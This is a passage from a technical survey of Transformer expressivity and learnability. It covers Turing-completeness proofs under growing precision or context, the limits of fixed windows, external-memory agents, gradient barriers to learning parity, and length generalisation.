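The counter machine itself is slow because it stores the tape as a number. A stack of 30 binary symbols becomes a number of at least a billion, and adding one more symbol means counting that number down to zero, with one generated token for each step. In the worst case, the chain of thought grows exponentially with the Turing machine's running time *t*, whereas the construction of Pérez and colleagues needs one token per Turing machine step. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) gives the context length of the counter machine construction as *n* plus up to $2^{O(t)}$ tokens, where *n* is the length of the input, compared with *n* + *t* for the earlier proofs.

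As with Dyck-1, the number of bits of precision must also grow with the logarithm of the text's length. If the length is exponential in *t*, the logarithm is proportional to *t*, as Brösamle and Eckstein note. A Turing machine that runs for 1,000 steps can therefore require on the order of a thousand bits, while about 40 are enough for Pérez and colleagues' construction. Minsky's machine, like the recurrent network, stores the tape in the digits of a few numbers and needs a similar number of bits.

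Some languages take fewer tokens. Parity takes one token for every two *a*'s plus one more, because its counter machine works on the counts directly instead of imitating a tape. For tasks that are naturally about numbers of symbols, the worst case is a poor guide to the number of tokens needed.

Brösamle and Eckstein call this the only result they know of showing that softmax Transformers are Turing-complete with one fixed set of weights. The Transformers in the theorem differ from standard ones in two ways. One is that they multiply attention scores by the logarithm of the text's length, a factor with no trained parameter. Without it, a few connected positions would lose their share of the attention weight as the text grew, as the first token did in Chiang and Cholak's experiment.

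The feed-forward layers may also use step activations, which return 1 for a positive number and 0 otherwise. A step function separates 0 from 1/*n* for every *n*, which the continuous layers of the Dyck-1 network cannot do. Jiang and colleagues regard the step function as a stand-in for a steep ReLU function, which can approximate it arbitrarily closely up to any given length. As with Dyck-1, however, using ReLU units would require a family of models for different maximum lengths instead of a single model.

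Yang and Chiang's method for compiling C-RASP needs neither addition when the program doesn't use the special encoding. The one-letter theorem therefore also holds for their softmax Transformers, again only if normalisation omits the small constant ε.

Jiang and colleagues also prove that an idealised learning procedure biased towards simple networks would learn all these languages at every length. They tested their predictions with gradient descent.

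### The experiments

Jiang and colleagues trained small decoders from scratch on five arithmetic tasks, with numbers written either in unary, as repeated letters, or in binary. Training inputs had up to 100 symbols and test inputs up to 300. Given an input, a model had to generate the list of transitions made by a counter machine they had built for the task, and an answer counted as correct only if the entire list matched.

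The models scored at least 99.7% on every task at every length in unary with no positional encoding, and 100% throughout in binary with the special encoding. The table gives the scores in binary without the encoding.

| Task | Unary example | Binary example | 1–100 symbols | 101–200 | 201–300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime | *aaaaa* | 101 | 95.0% | 0.40% | 0% |
| Power of two | *aaaaaaaa* | 11#1000 | 82.8% | 0.06% | 0% |
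| Division without remainder | *aaaaaabb* | 110#10 | 76.4% | 0.02% | 0% |
| Greatest common divisor | *aaaabbbbbbcc* | 100#110#10 | 70.2% | 0.03% | 0% |
| Multiplication | *aabbbcccccc* | 10#11#110 | 64.4% | 0.02% | 0% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that unary inputs generalise without a positional encoding and that binary inputs need a relative one, as their theorems predict. The scores fit this conclusion, but the models cannot have been carrying out the construction from the proof, because converting a binary input of 100 digits into numbers would take more than 2¹⁰¹ tokens, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰. According to the paper's appendix, the lists for unary inputs contained one transition per input symbol, and the binary lists followed the same scheme.

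It is also doubtful that the binary models did any arithmetic. Those with the special encoding had one layer with one head. Even with 300 input symbols and as many generated tokens, the text had only about 600 positions, and the encoding connects each of these to at most the first eight. A one-layer model cannot detect the order of the input symbols after those eight positions. Swapping a 0 and a 1 in the middle of a 200-digit number gives a different number, which may be prime when the original is not, yet the model generates the same list for both. Since the model matched the correct lists 100% of the time, those lists can hardly have depended on the order of such digits, so they can't have shown whether the number was prime.

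The unary tests have a different weakness. Jiang and colleagues drew the strings at random from the alphabet without requiring the letters to be in order. Of the 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 *a*'s and *b*'s, only 101 have all the *a*'s first, so on the tasks with two or three letters, almost none of the strings belonged to the language. A high score on those tasks means that a model reproduced the machine's steps on strings the machine should reject.

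The prime task in unary does not have this problem, because there is only one string of each length. A model with one layer, one head and vectors of width 32 was trained on at most 100 different inputs and then reproduced the lists for the 200 longer ones without a mistake. This is good evidence that a small softmax Transformer can learn to choose its next step from running counts and still do so correctly at three times the training length. But the model learned from lists that already contained every step, so the result doesn't show that it would learn such a procedure from answers alone.

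In the binary comparison, the models without the special encoding probably did not fail on longer inputs for lack of capacity, since they were larger, with six layers, four heads and vectors of width 256. But Jiang and colleagues did not test any of the encodings in common use. Their encoding adds information about the binary digits of each position, which could help a model keep track of its place in any list, even one unrelated to the proof. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of this particular encoding from the benefit of having any position information at all.

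## What one fixed model with rounding and a finite context can compute

Every simulation of a Turing machine so far lets the network use more bits per number, attend to more text, or both as the computation grows. A deployed language model has fixed weights, rounds its numbers to a fixed format and attends to a limited number of tokens, its context window. A simple counting argument proves that such a model cannot be Turing-complete on its own.

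A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of eight has 50,000⁸, or about 4 × 10³⁷, possible windows. Suppose it always picks the highest-scoring token and drops the oldest one when the window is full. Each full window then determines the next. Unless the model stops first, some window must recur within about 4 × 10³⁷ steps, and the model then repeats itself forever. Running it until it stops or repeats a window therefore shows whether it ever stops, whereas no procedure can determine this for all Turing machines. If the input has more than eight tokens, the model's answer depends only on the last eight, so it cannot decide parity.

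The same argument applies to a window of a million tokens, but the number of possible windows then has about 4.7 million digits, so the repetition has no practical consequence. A laptop without added storage is also finite, since its memory has a fixed number of bits. People still call its programming languages Turing-complete because the same program keeps working when someone adds storage. So for Transformers, it matters what has to grow with the problem and whether the network has to change when it does.

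### A longer window with the same weights

Li and Wang (2025) proved in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* that for every Turing machine, some Transformer with a fixed number of weights and fixed precision simulates it on inputs of every length, provided the context window is long enough.

Their proof uses a machine that Emil Post described in 1936, a finite automaton with a queue. At each step the machine removes the symbol at the front of the queue, changes state and adds a symbol at the back. Such a machine can recognise $a^nb^n$ by crossing off one *a* and one *b* each time it goes through the queue. With a bar as the end marker, the queue for *aabb* changes as follows.

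| | Queue |
|---|---|
| Start | a a b b \| |
| After the first pass | X a X b \| |
| After the second pass | X X X X \| |
| Third pass | no letters left, accept |

On *aab*, the second pass finds an *a* but no *b*, so the machine rejects the string. Its state also records whether an *a* has come after a *b*.

The Transformer's window serves as the queue. Each token contains a symbol and a state. To generate the next token, the network needs the symbol in the oldest token and the state in the newest. The positional encoding marks the oldest token with a 2, the newest with a 1 and all others with a 0. One hard-attention head selects the token with the highest mark, and a feed-forward layer looks up the machine's rule for that symbol and state. The oldest token then drops out of the window as the new one enters. On *aabb* the model generates 15 tokens and never needs more than five in its window.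 Because the head puts all its weight on one token, the attention weights don't shrink as the window grows, and a fixed number of bits is enough.

To handle a longer input, someone has to lengthen the window and move the mark to the new oldest position, but the rest of the model stays the same. With softmax, the attention scores would also have to grow with the logarithm of the window length.

Li and Wang also proved a converse. If the window has length *s*(*n*) for inputs of length *n*, with *s*(*n*) at least *n*, these Transformers solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine solves with memory proportional to *s*(*n*). The window therefore has to grow with the memory a computation needs, not its running time. For example, solving a Sokoban puzzle takes memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the puzzle, while most researchers expect the time to grow faster than any polynomial.

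The construction is slow because the whole queue must cycle through before the machine can return to an earlier cell. Simulating *t* steps with *s* cells takes up to about *t* · *s* tokens, or a billion for a million steps on 1,000 cells. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) reduces the number of tokens per step from *s* to $s^c$, where *c* can be arbitrarily small given enough heads and layers. With *c* = 0.1 and 1,000 cells, $s^c$ is about 2.

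### Low precision and a slowly growing network

Brösamle and Eckstein keep softmax and rounding but let the network grow. Its depth and width are proportional to log *t* for running times of up to *t* steps.

As in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, each generated token records one step of the machine, and the network has to find the latest token that wrote to the current cell. The earlier construction relies on tiny score differences, which rounding would destroy. Brösamle and Eckstein write every position in binary, with +1 for the digit 1 and −1 for the digit 0. Position 5 (0101) becomes (−1, 1, −1, 1), and position 7 (0111) becomes (−1, 1, 1, 1). The dot product of position 5 with itself is 4, and with position 7 it is 2. Two different positions differ in at least one digit, so their dot product is at least 2 lower than that of a position with itself, however long the text is.

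The network writes the head position into the text in binary after every *r* steps, where *r* is the number of binary digits in a position. At later tokens, it reconstructs the current position by collecting those digits and adding the moves made since then, one move per layer.

The network finds the position of the latest write one binary digit at a time. Suppose the writes to a cell are at positions 3, 5 and 6, which are 011, 101 and 110 in binary. One layer finds that at least one of these positions starts with 1, the next layer finds that at least one starts with 11, and a third finds that none is 111. The latest write is therefore at 110, or position 6. This search takes one layer per digit, which is one reason the depth grows with log *t*.

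Softmax still gives a little weight to the wrong tokens. If the best score leads the next by β, the total difference between softmax and hard attention weights over *n* tokens is at most $2ne^{-\beta}$. For a million tokens and β = 20, that is about 0.004. With keys of 100 entries, the best score leads by at least 0.1 before scaling, so multiplying the scores by 200 makes β at least 20.

All entries in the network's vectors are −1, 0 or 1, which Brösamle and Eckstein call ternary activations. After each attention layer, a feed-forward layer moves any value within 1/4 of one of these numbers back to it, so errors from softmax and rounding do not accumulate. This correction does not work for constructions that store fractions such as 1/*i*, because these take as many different values as there are positions, and the layer's width would have to match that number.

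The table compares growth rates, leaving out constant factors, for a machine that takes *t* steps and uses *s* cells.

| Construction | Depth and width | Bits per number | Generated tokens | Context | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues; Merrill and Sabharwal | fixed | log *t* | *t* | *t* | hard |
| Jiang and colleagues | fixed | *t* | up to exponential in *t* | up to exponential in *t* | softmax |
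| Li and Wang, with one layer | fixed | fixed | *t* · *s* | *s* | hard |
| Li and Wang, with more heads and layers | fixed | fixed | *t* · $s^c$ | *s* | hard |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | log *t* | log log *t* | *t* | *t* | softmax |
| The same, with summaries | log *s* | log log *s* | *t* | *s* | softmax |

In the last row, the model regularly writes a summary containing the tape, the state and the head position, then continues from the summary alone. How often it does this depends on the length of the previous summary, because summarizing too often would multiply the total number of tokens and summarizing too rarely would lengthen the context. Yang, Srebro and colleagues had proved a similar theorem in 2025, with hard attention and logarithmic precision.

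The network in these constructions grows very slowly with the number of steps. Going from a million steps to a billion raises the number of binary digits from 20 to 30, which multiplies the number of weights by about 3.4. According to Brösamle and Eckstein, bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. But each network has only enough digits for a limited number of positions, so the constructions give a family of models rather than a single one.

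### The Sudoku experiment

Brösamle and Eckstein then asked whether their theorem is a better guide to training than the theorems that fix the model's size and let its precision grow. When a model fails on long contexts, their result suggests using a larger network, while the earlier results suggest using more bits of precision.

In one experiment, small Transformers were trained to imitate a standard search algorithm on difficult Sudokus. The algorithm fills in the cell with the fewest remaining options and backtracks when it gets stuck. The model has to write out every step. All models in the main comparison had vectors of width 512 and eight attention heads, and were trained on 20 billion tokens.

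Models that wrote summaries needed about six layers, and adding more helped little. Without summaries, six-layer models did well when the training puzzles needed at most 2¹³ tokens (8,192), though they failed on puzzles that needed many more tokens than those in training. The six-layer model trained on puzzles needing up to 2¹⁴ tokens (16,384) did badly even on puzzles well below that limit, and longer training helped only partly. The problem disappeared with eight layers. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made no visible difference.

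The result with eight layers is consistent with the theorem, but also with any account in which larger networks learn harder tasks more easily. The result on precision is more specific, though it does not rule out that many more bits would help. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, 32 bits would not have been enough for texts this long either.

Using summaries, a model with 12 layers and width 768, trained on Sudoku puzzles of up to 4,096 tokens, solved 99.96% of 10,000 random test puzzles. It also solved 92 of the 100 hardest, which took between one and nine million tokens each. A Sudoku needs the same amount of memory however long the search takes, so the model never had to handle a longer segment than in training. The test therefore shows that the model generalised to longer running times, but not that it can handle larger memories.

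### A fixed window and a list outside it

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object to the label "Turing-complete" for results in which the window or the precision grows. They compare these results to theorems about circuits, where each input length has its own circuit. In their view, Turing completeness requires one fixed system for all lengths. The system consists of a model with a fixed window and fixed precision, a rule for picking the next token, and a program called the context manager that decides which tokens the model sees. They argue that the system's power depends more on the context manager than on the model.

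If the manager summarises, the model condenses the contents of a nearly full window into a summary of limited length and then reads on. The summary is the system's only record of the earlier input, and there are only finitely many possible summaries, so the system is a finite automaton and can recognise only regular languages. Several coding assistants, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, have commands that compress the context in this way.

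How much this limit matters depends on the language. It has no practical effect for Dyck-1, even though Dyck-1 is not regular, because a summary can hold a 100-digit number, which is enough to count the open brackets in any string that could physically exist. The limit does matter for palindromes, because the system has to remember the whole first half. A summary of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 contains about 15,600 bits, so it cannot distinguish all first halves of 16,000 letters. The limit does not apply to the summaries in Brösamle and Eckstein's theorem, because they contain the entire tape and grow with it.

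A manager can also keep the text in a list outside the model. At each step it gives the model the first few tokens of the list, deletes the first one and adds the model's new token at the end. The list stays as long as the input, so the system can compute only what a Turing machine can with memory proportional to the input length. Cui and colleagues show that it can compute all of that, even if the model reads only two tokens at a time. For example, it can recognise palindromes.

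This is the queue from Li and Wang's proof, moved outside the context window. Dale Schuurmans and colleagues proved in 2024 that if the model may add two tokens per step instead of one, the list can grow and the system becomes Turing-complete. Giving the model a memory that it can read and write freely also makes the system Turing-complete. Cui and colleagues restrict the manager to simple operations on lists, because a manager that could run Python programs would make the system Turing-complete whatever the model did.

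They count Li and Wang's theorem among the results with a growing window, and both sides are right about their own setting. The theorem's weights never change, and its window serves as the tape, which can grow without making a Turing machine a different machine. But a Turing machine doesn't need a tape limit set in advance, whereas Li and Wang's positional encoding has to mark the far end of the window before the computation starts. An outside program could solve this by starting with a short window and doubling it whenever the simulated machine runs out of space. Together with that program, one set of weights would be Turing-complete. A deployed model has a maximum window, so it remains finite, like a laptop. *Ask, and it shall be given* also treats the bounded window as a limitation of existing proofs.

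### What fixed weights exclude even with an unlimited window

In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) let the model attend to text of any length and generate any number of tokens. They consider standard decoders with softmax and rotary positional encodings, a common type of relative encoding that rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position.

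The proof first covers fixed precision. The rounded angles can take only finitely many values, so the positional encoding repeats with some period. In a sum 1 + 1 + 1 + ... with enough terms, adding a whole period of further terms changes nothing in the network. Either the extra tokens get attention weights that round to zero, or so many tokens have equal weight that the sum in the softmax formula overflows and the head returns zero in the number format used in the proof. The network then generates the same text for two sums with different values. Therefore, no fixed-precision network of this kind can do arithmetic at every length, whatever its weights are.

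Li and Wang's Transformer also has fixed precision and a window that can grow, yet it can do arithmetic at every length. This is compatible with Qiao and colleagues' theorem because Li and Wang adjust the positional encoding to the window's length, whereas Qiao and colleagues keep it fixed. Li and Wang's network also uses hard attention, which avoids the errors that come from rounding many small attention weights.

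With exact arithmetic the limit is dilution. Qiao and colleagues proved that changing one token in a text of length *n*, other than the last, changes the output of a network with *L* layers by at most

$$C\,\frac{(\ln n)^{L-1}}{n},$$

where *C* depends on the network. Hahn's earlier bound, of order 1/*n*, has no logarithms because it covers networks in which every position attends to the whole string. With a causal mask, early positions see only a few tokens. If the first token changes and attention is uniform, the change makes up 1/2 of the average at position 2, 1/3 at position 3 and so on. In the second layer, the last position averages all these changes. Their sum is about ln *n*, so the result is of order (ln *n*)/*n*, and each further layer can add another logarithm. Qiao and colleagues constructed networks that reach this rate at every depth, so the logarithms are unavoidable.

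For deep networks, the bound is of little use at practical lengths. With 12 layers and 1,000 tokens, the fraction is about 1.7 million, and it drops below 1 only for texts longer than about 5 × 10¹⁷ tokens, even before multiplying by *C*.

Like Hahn's, the bound rules out correct computation only if the network must also be confident, which here means that its chosen token always scores higher than the second-best by a fixed margin. Chain of thought does not remove this limit. If two long inputs differ in one symbol but have different answers, as in parity, the two generated texts must differ somewhere. Up to that point the network's two inputs differ only in that symbol, so it cannot choose different next tokens by a fixed margin.

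The argument applies to every problem, including arithmetic, that has infinitely many pairs of inputs that are close in this sense but have different answers. The inputs in a pair may differ in more than one symbol, as long as the number of differences grows more slowly than *n* raised to some power below 1. The Turing-complete constructions avoid the limit by using hard attention or, in Jiang and colleagues' case, by multiplying the attention scores by log *n*.

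Qiao and colleagues also prove, without the margin, that training has zero probability of producing a network that is correct on all inputs. The theorem's first main condition is that the trained weights are random and follow a continuous distribution, so that no single setting has positive probability. The second is that each input has few acceptable chains of thought. When the inputs in a pair differ in a fixed number of symbols, the number of acceptable chains must grow more slowly than roughly the square root of *n*.

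The proof fixes all the weights except the constants that the output layer adds to the token scores. For each pair of similar inputs, the difference between two of these constants must lie in an interval, and the width of these intervals shrinks to zero as the inputs get longer. If only one chain of thought is acceptable, at most one value of the difference remains possible, and a continuous distribution gives that value probability zero.

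The theorem concerns correctness at every length, so a trained network could still make no mistakes on any text up to a billion tokens. Qiao and colleagues point out that the theorem also does not apply to networks with rounded numbers, since these have finitely many possible weight settings and each setting can have positive probability. Every network that runs on a computer uses rounded numbers. Whether a standard Transformer with exact arithmetic is Turing-complete without these conditions remains open.

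### Agents with a memory

Qiao and colleagues proved that low-precision Transformers can simulate a Turing machine if they can use an external memory. Their agent consists of two Transformers, a memory of unlimited length and four simple tools. The memory contains the Turing machine's tape, with the current state written just before the cell under the head. For example, 1 ⟨q3⟩ 0 1 means that the machine is in state 3 and reading the 0. Each round of the agent simulates one step of the machine.

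1. The decision model checks whether the machine has halted.
2. A tool extracts the part of the memory around the head, here 1 ⟨q3⟩ 0.
3. The execution model applies the machine's rule. If the rule is to write 1, move right and go to state 5, it returns 1 1 ⟨q5⟩.
4. A tool puts this back, and the memory becomes 1 1 ⟨q5⟩ 1.

The execution model's input is never more than a few tokens, so it doesn't need a long context window or precise numbers. The size of both models depends on the number of states and symbols in the machine, but not on the input or the running time. The tools are the same for every machine, and one Transformer can serve as both models if a special token indicates its role.

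The decision model reads the whole memory, so its context still grows. It only has to detect a halting mark, and rounding makes this easier because the attention weights on all other tokens round to zero and cannot dilute the mark. A tool that looked for the mark would remove the need for a growing context. The unlimited storage would then be in ordinary software, as when a deployed agent keeps notes in files.

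To test the idea, Qiao and colleagues gave three language models 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators. In one setting, the model had to answer in a single response. In the other, it chose the next operator, a tool fetched that operator's two numbers, the model computed the result, and a tool wrote it back.

At 30 operators, the agent was more accurate than the single response by 23 percentage points with Llama 3.1 8B, 18 with Qwen3 8B and 35 with GLM-4.5-Air. Across all expressions, the agent with GLM-4.5-Air got 83.4% right, compared with 72.9% for the single response. It made fewer mathematical errors (126 compared with 341) but more errors from truncated or badly formatted answers (90 compared with 11). On short expressions, the agent was sometimes no better than the single response, or worse.

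These expressions are far too short for any of the theorems to apply, so the experiment measures reliability rather than computational power. A single response was also limited to 1,024 tokens, while an agent working through 30 operators made 60 calls of up to 512 tokens each. The 1,024-token limit probably explains few of GLM-4.5-Air's errors, because its single responses were rarely truncated or malformed.

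The completeness theorem assumes that every call returns the right result. In practice, a wrong result goes into the memory and affects everything after it. If each call were right 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 60 calls would be right only about 55% of the time.

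## Why a function that can be represented may still not be learned

In the constructions so far, people who already knew an algorithm wrote it into the weights. A training procedure has only examples to learn from. It can fail because too many functions fit the examples, because it cannot find weights that fit them, or because weights that work on short inputs fail on longer ones. These problems have different causes, so solving one may not solve the others.

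### Data: many functions fit the same examples

A Boolean function on 10-bit inputs assigns 0 or 1 to each of the 1,024 possible inputs. If a learner knows the right values for 512 of them, the other 512 could be anything, so 2⁵¹² functions, or about 10¹⁵⁴, fit the examples perfectly. On any new input, exactly half of these functions give 1. A class of networks that can represent every such function contains them all, and the examples give no reason to prefer the right one.

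The learner's position improves if it knows that the target belongs to a smaller class of *N* functions. Suppose it picks any member of the class that fits the examples. A function with an error rate above ε fits *m* independent random examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. Adding this up over all *N* functions shows that

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{\ln N+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

examples are enough to keep the error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For all Boolean functions on 10 bits, an error of 1% and 99% confidence, the formula gives about 71,000 examples, which is useless because there are only 1,024 inputs. Turing machines with six states and four tape symbols are a much smaller class. Each of the 24 entries in such a machine's table has 6 × 4 × 2 = 48 options, so there are 48²⁴ machines, and about 9,750 examples are enough. The running time does not appear in this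 calculation.

The networks that simulate these machines belong to a far larger class, so the small number does not automatically apply to them. Wei, Chen and Ma (2023), in *Statistically Meaningful Approximation*, proposed a stricter standard for approximation theorems. The usual standard is that for every target, some network in the class has an error of at most ε. Their standard requires a training loss such that, for every target, with probability 0.99 over *n* random examples, the network that minimises the loss on those examples has an error of at most ε on new inputs.

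Their loss is lower for networks that still give the right answer when their weights are disturbed. Suppose a network multiplies the input 1 by a hundred weights, all equal to 1, and accepts if the result is above 0.5. Lowering every weight by 3% changes the result to 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, so the network rejects. If a rounding step after each multiplication returns 1 for anything above 2/3, every weight can drop by almost a third without changing the answer. The number of examples needed then depends on how much disturbance the network tolerates, and only logarithmically on its number of weights.

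A very small disturbance can break a construction that stores fractions such as 1/*T*. Wei and colleagues instead write positions in binary and, like Brösamle and Eckstein, search for the latest write to a cell one digit at a time. They prove that Transformers can learn, in their sense, every Turing machine with at most *k* states and an alphabet of size |*A*| that stops within *T* steps. The number of examples needed is polynomial in *k*, |*A*| and log *T*. Increasing *T* from a million to a billion raises log₂ *T* only from about 20 to about 30, whereas the known bounds for earlier constructions would grow at least in proportion to *T*.

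The training examples contain only the Turing machine's final output. Wei and colleagues' theorem assumes that the learner finds the minimum of the loss, but they describe this loss as computationally intractable to optimise and leave the question of optimisation open.

Ordinary training uses a simpler loss, but it may still favour some functions over others. One model of this preference is Guess & Check, a procedure that draws weights at random until they fit all the examples. It would take far too long in practice, but it tends to return functions that many weight settings compute, and a large network can compute a simple function with many different weight settings.

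In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) quantified the benefit of Guess & Check for fixed-precision Transformers. Suppose a network with four layers and width 256 learns a function that a network with two layers and width 16 can compute. Ignoring constants and the alphabet's contribution, their bound on the number of examples is about 262,000 for a learner that picks any fitting network and about 25,000 for Guess & Check.

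### Optimisation: the gradient may contain almost no signal

Gradient descent fails to find some functions that a small network can represent and that few examples are enough to identify. The standard example is parity over an unknown subset of the input bits. Someone secretly chooses 10 of 100 bits, and each input's label is whether an odd number of those 10 bits are 1.

A small network can compute this function. Its weights add up the ten chosen bits to get a sum *s*, and ten ReLU units compute

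$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2)-\dots-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-9),$$

which alternates between 0 and 1 as *s* goes from 0 to 10. Few examples are needed, too. There are C(100,10) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³ possible subsets, and each random example rules out about half of the wrong ones. After 60 examples, the chance that any wrong subset still fits is below 1 in 60,000.

Parity is hard to learn because a nearly correct subset of bits predicts the label no better than a random one. If a guess contains nine of the ten right bits and one wrong bit, its answer is wrong whenever the missing bit and the wrong bit differ, which happens on exactly half of all inputs. Any two different parities likewise disagree on half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated when labels are written as +1 and −1.

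*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) proves a theorem about how this affects the gradient, the list of numbers that determines how training changes each weight. Let $\mathcal H$ be the set of possible targets, and let $F_h(w)$ be the average loss over all inputs when the weights are $w$ and the target is $h$. The theorem has three conditions.

- The average of $h(x)^2$ over all inputs is at most 1 for every target, and any two different targets are uncorrelated.
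- The network's output is a differentiable function of the weights, and the average squared length of its derivative is at most $G(w)^2$.
- The loss is either the squared error or, for targets with the values ±1, a function of output times label that changes no faster than its argument.

If *h* is drawn uniformly from $\mathcal H$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\big\|\nabla F_h(w)-\mathbb{E}_{h'}\nabla F_{h'}(w)\big\|^2\ \le\ \frac{G(w)^2}{|\mathcal H|}.$$

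The left-hand side measures how much the gradient depends on which target is the right one. For the squared error, the target enters the gradient only through its correlation with the derivative of the network's output. Because the targets are uncorrelated with each other, the squares of these correlations add up to at most $G(w)^2$ over the whole set, so their average is at most $G(w)^2/|\mathcal H|$.

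There are 161,700 possible subsets of 3 bits out of 100, so the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically at most *G*/402 in size. For subsets of 10 bits, it is at most about *G*/4,200,000. Training estimates the gradient from a batch of *m* examples, with a random error of roughly *G*/√*m*. The part that depends on the target is distinguishable from this error only when *m* is at least about as large as the number of possible subsets, which is 161,700 for 3 bits and 17 trillion for 10 bits. The theorem covers every architecture, so a wider or deeper network helps only if it makes *G* larger.

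Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to compute the parity of a subset of the input bits, where the subset could be any size. The networks were wide enough to represent every such parity, but at around 30 bits, where there are about a billion subsets, they no longer did better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

The theorem describes one gradient at a time. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) draws the conclusion for a whole training run. When a network of polynomial size trains for a polynomial number of steps on large batches, with a little random noise in each gradient, it learns parity over a random subset of *k* bits only if *k* stays constant as the number of input bits grows.

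They also proved that this does not hold for every use of gradient descent. If each step uses a single example and training starts from specially designed weights, which people do not use in practice, a network can learn anything that some efficient algorithm can learn, including parity over any subset. The gradient from a single example can reveal that example completely, and the starting weights can make the network run another learning algorithm on it.

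Ordinary networks do learn parity over small subsets of the input bits. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) reports that a variety of networks learn parity over *k* of *n* bits in about $n^{O(k)}$ steps, close to the known lower limits for learners that use only approximate averages over the data. Accuracy stays at chance for a long time and then rises abruptly, although the weights move towards the solution throughout.

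Parity as a formal language is a different problem, because it is always taken over all the bits. That leaves only one candidate function, so the theorem's bound is no obstacle to learning it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that parity over a known set of bits isn't hard in this sense and that an LSTM can learn it. When Transformers fail on the language of strings with an even number of 1s, there must be another reason, such as the shrinking margin in Hahn's bound or the loss that oscillated around Chiang and Cholak's solution.

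### Intermediate steps in the training data

The hidden subset becomes much easier to find if each training example also lists the running parities, meaning the parity of the first chosen bit, of the first two, and so on up to all ten. The first of these labels is a copy of one input bit, so it has 100 candidates. Each later label combines the previous one, which the learner can see, with one more bit, so it has at most 100 candidates too. The learner can then replace one search among 17 trillion subsets with ten searches among at most 100 bits each, and the signal in each is about *G*/10.

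Kim and Suzuki (2024) proved in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that a one-layer Transformer needs many steps of gradient-based training with finite precision to learn parity over *k* bits without intermediate labels. A single gradient step is enough if the loss includes the intermediate parities and the network sees the correct earlier ones during training.

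Intermediate steps in the training data do not always help a model learn a task. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) shows this with a small search problem. Several chains of nodes lead away from a common start. The model receives all the links in random order, together with the last node of one chain, and has to write out that chain from the start. Only the first step, choosing the right chain, is hard. During training the model sees the correct previous node, so it can find each later node by looking up one link, and predicting those nodes does not teach it to search backwards from the end. Decoders can express the task, but under ordinary next-token training they did no better than picking a chain at random, even with only nine nodes. Hiding some of the earlier nodes during training made the task learnable on small graphs, though success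 fell as the graphs grew.

Training on intermediate steps can also overcome a limit that more input-output examples cannot. In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that no learner can identify every computable function from pairs of inputs and outputs, even if it receives examples forever and only has to settle on the right program eventually. Trying programs in order of length does not work, because the learner cannot always tell whether a program that hasn't yet produced an answer is slow or will never stop. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) gets around this by training on records of what an algorithm reads, writes and does at each step. A learner can compare a candidate program with these records one step at a time.

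They trained small recurrent networks that work on an external grid of symbols. After training on 25 records of binary additions with at most three digits per number, a network performed every step correctly on numbers of 5,000 digits, the longest they tested. As with the agents of Qiao and colleagues, the memory is outside the network, so the network only has to learn a finite table of rules. The records therefore have to contain enough of the rules, but they can be short.

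### Length: which solutions extend beyond the training data

The problem of the 512 examples recurs when a Transformer that answers in a single pass learns from short strings. Many networks give the same answers on all strings of up to 50 symbols but different answers on longer ones, so the trained model's answers on longer strings depend on which of these networks training tends to find.

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, conjectured that Transformers tend to learn short programs in a suitable language. They started from RASP, a programming language by Gail Weiss and colleagues in which every operation corresponds to something a Transformer layer can do. Their version, RASP-L, removes operations that a Transformer can represent but would probably find hard to learn. Numbers are 8-bit integers, and a program may compare positions or move to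 the next or previous one but may not do other arithmetic on them, such as halving.

According to the RASP-L conjecture, a Transformer that has fully learned its training data is likely to generalise to longer inputs under three conditions. A single Transformer must be able to solve the task at every length, a short RASP-L program must solve it, and no shorter program can fit the training data but fail on longer inputs. Whether the last condition holds depends on the training data. When Zhou and colleagues trained models to count from one number to another only on sequences of a single length, the models did not generalise at all. Models trained on varied lengths of up to 60 were nearly perfect at lengths up to 150.

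Copying shows how the program a task requires can affect generalisation to longer strings. If all symbols in a string are different, a model can copy it by finding the current symbol in the original and writing the one that followed it. This takes only a short program in RASP-L, and models trained on strings of at most 40 symbols generalised to strings of 50. With only two symbols in the alphabet, each symbol occurs in many places, so a model has to keep track of exact positions. Models trained on this version failed on longer strings.

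The conjecture also suggested how to rewrite a difficult task. Parity has no short RASP-L program that works in a single pass, but it has one if the model may write down the running parity next to labels that mark its place in the input. Most models trained in this format on strings of more than 35 symbols were nearly perfect on strings of 50.

### A guarantee for an idealised learner

RASP-L has no complete formal definition, so nobody could prove that a task lies outside it. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, replaced the conjecture with a theorem about a precisely defined learner. For each *n*, the learner is given the correct outputs for all inputs of length up to *n*/2. Among the Transformers with context length *n* that reproduce these outputs exactly, it returns one that is almost as simple as possible.

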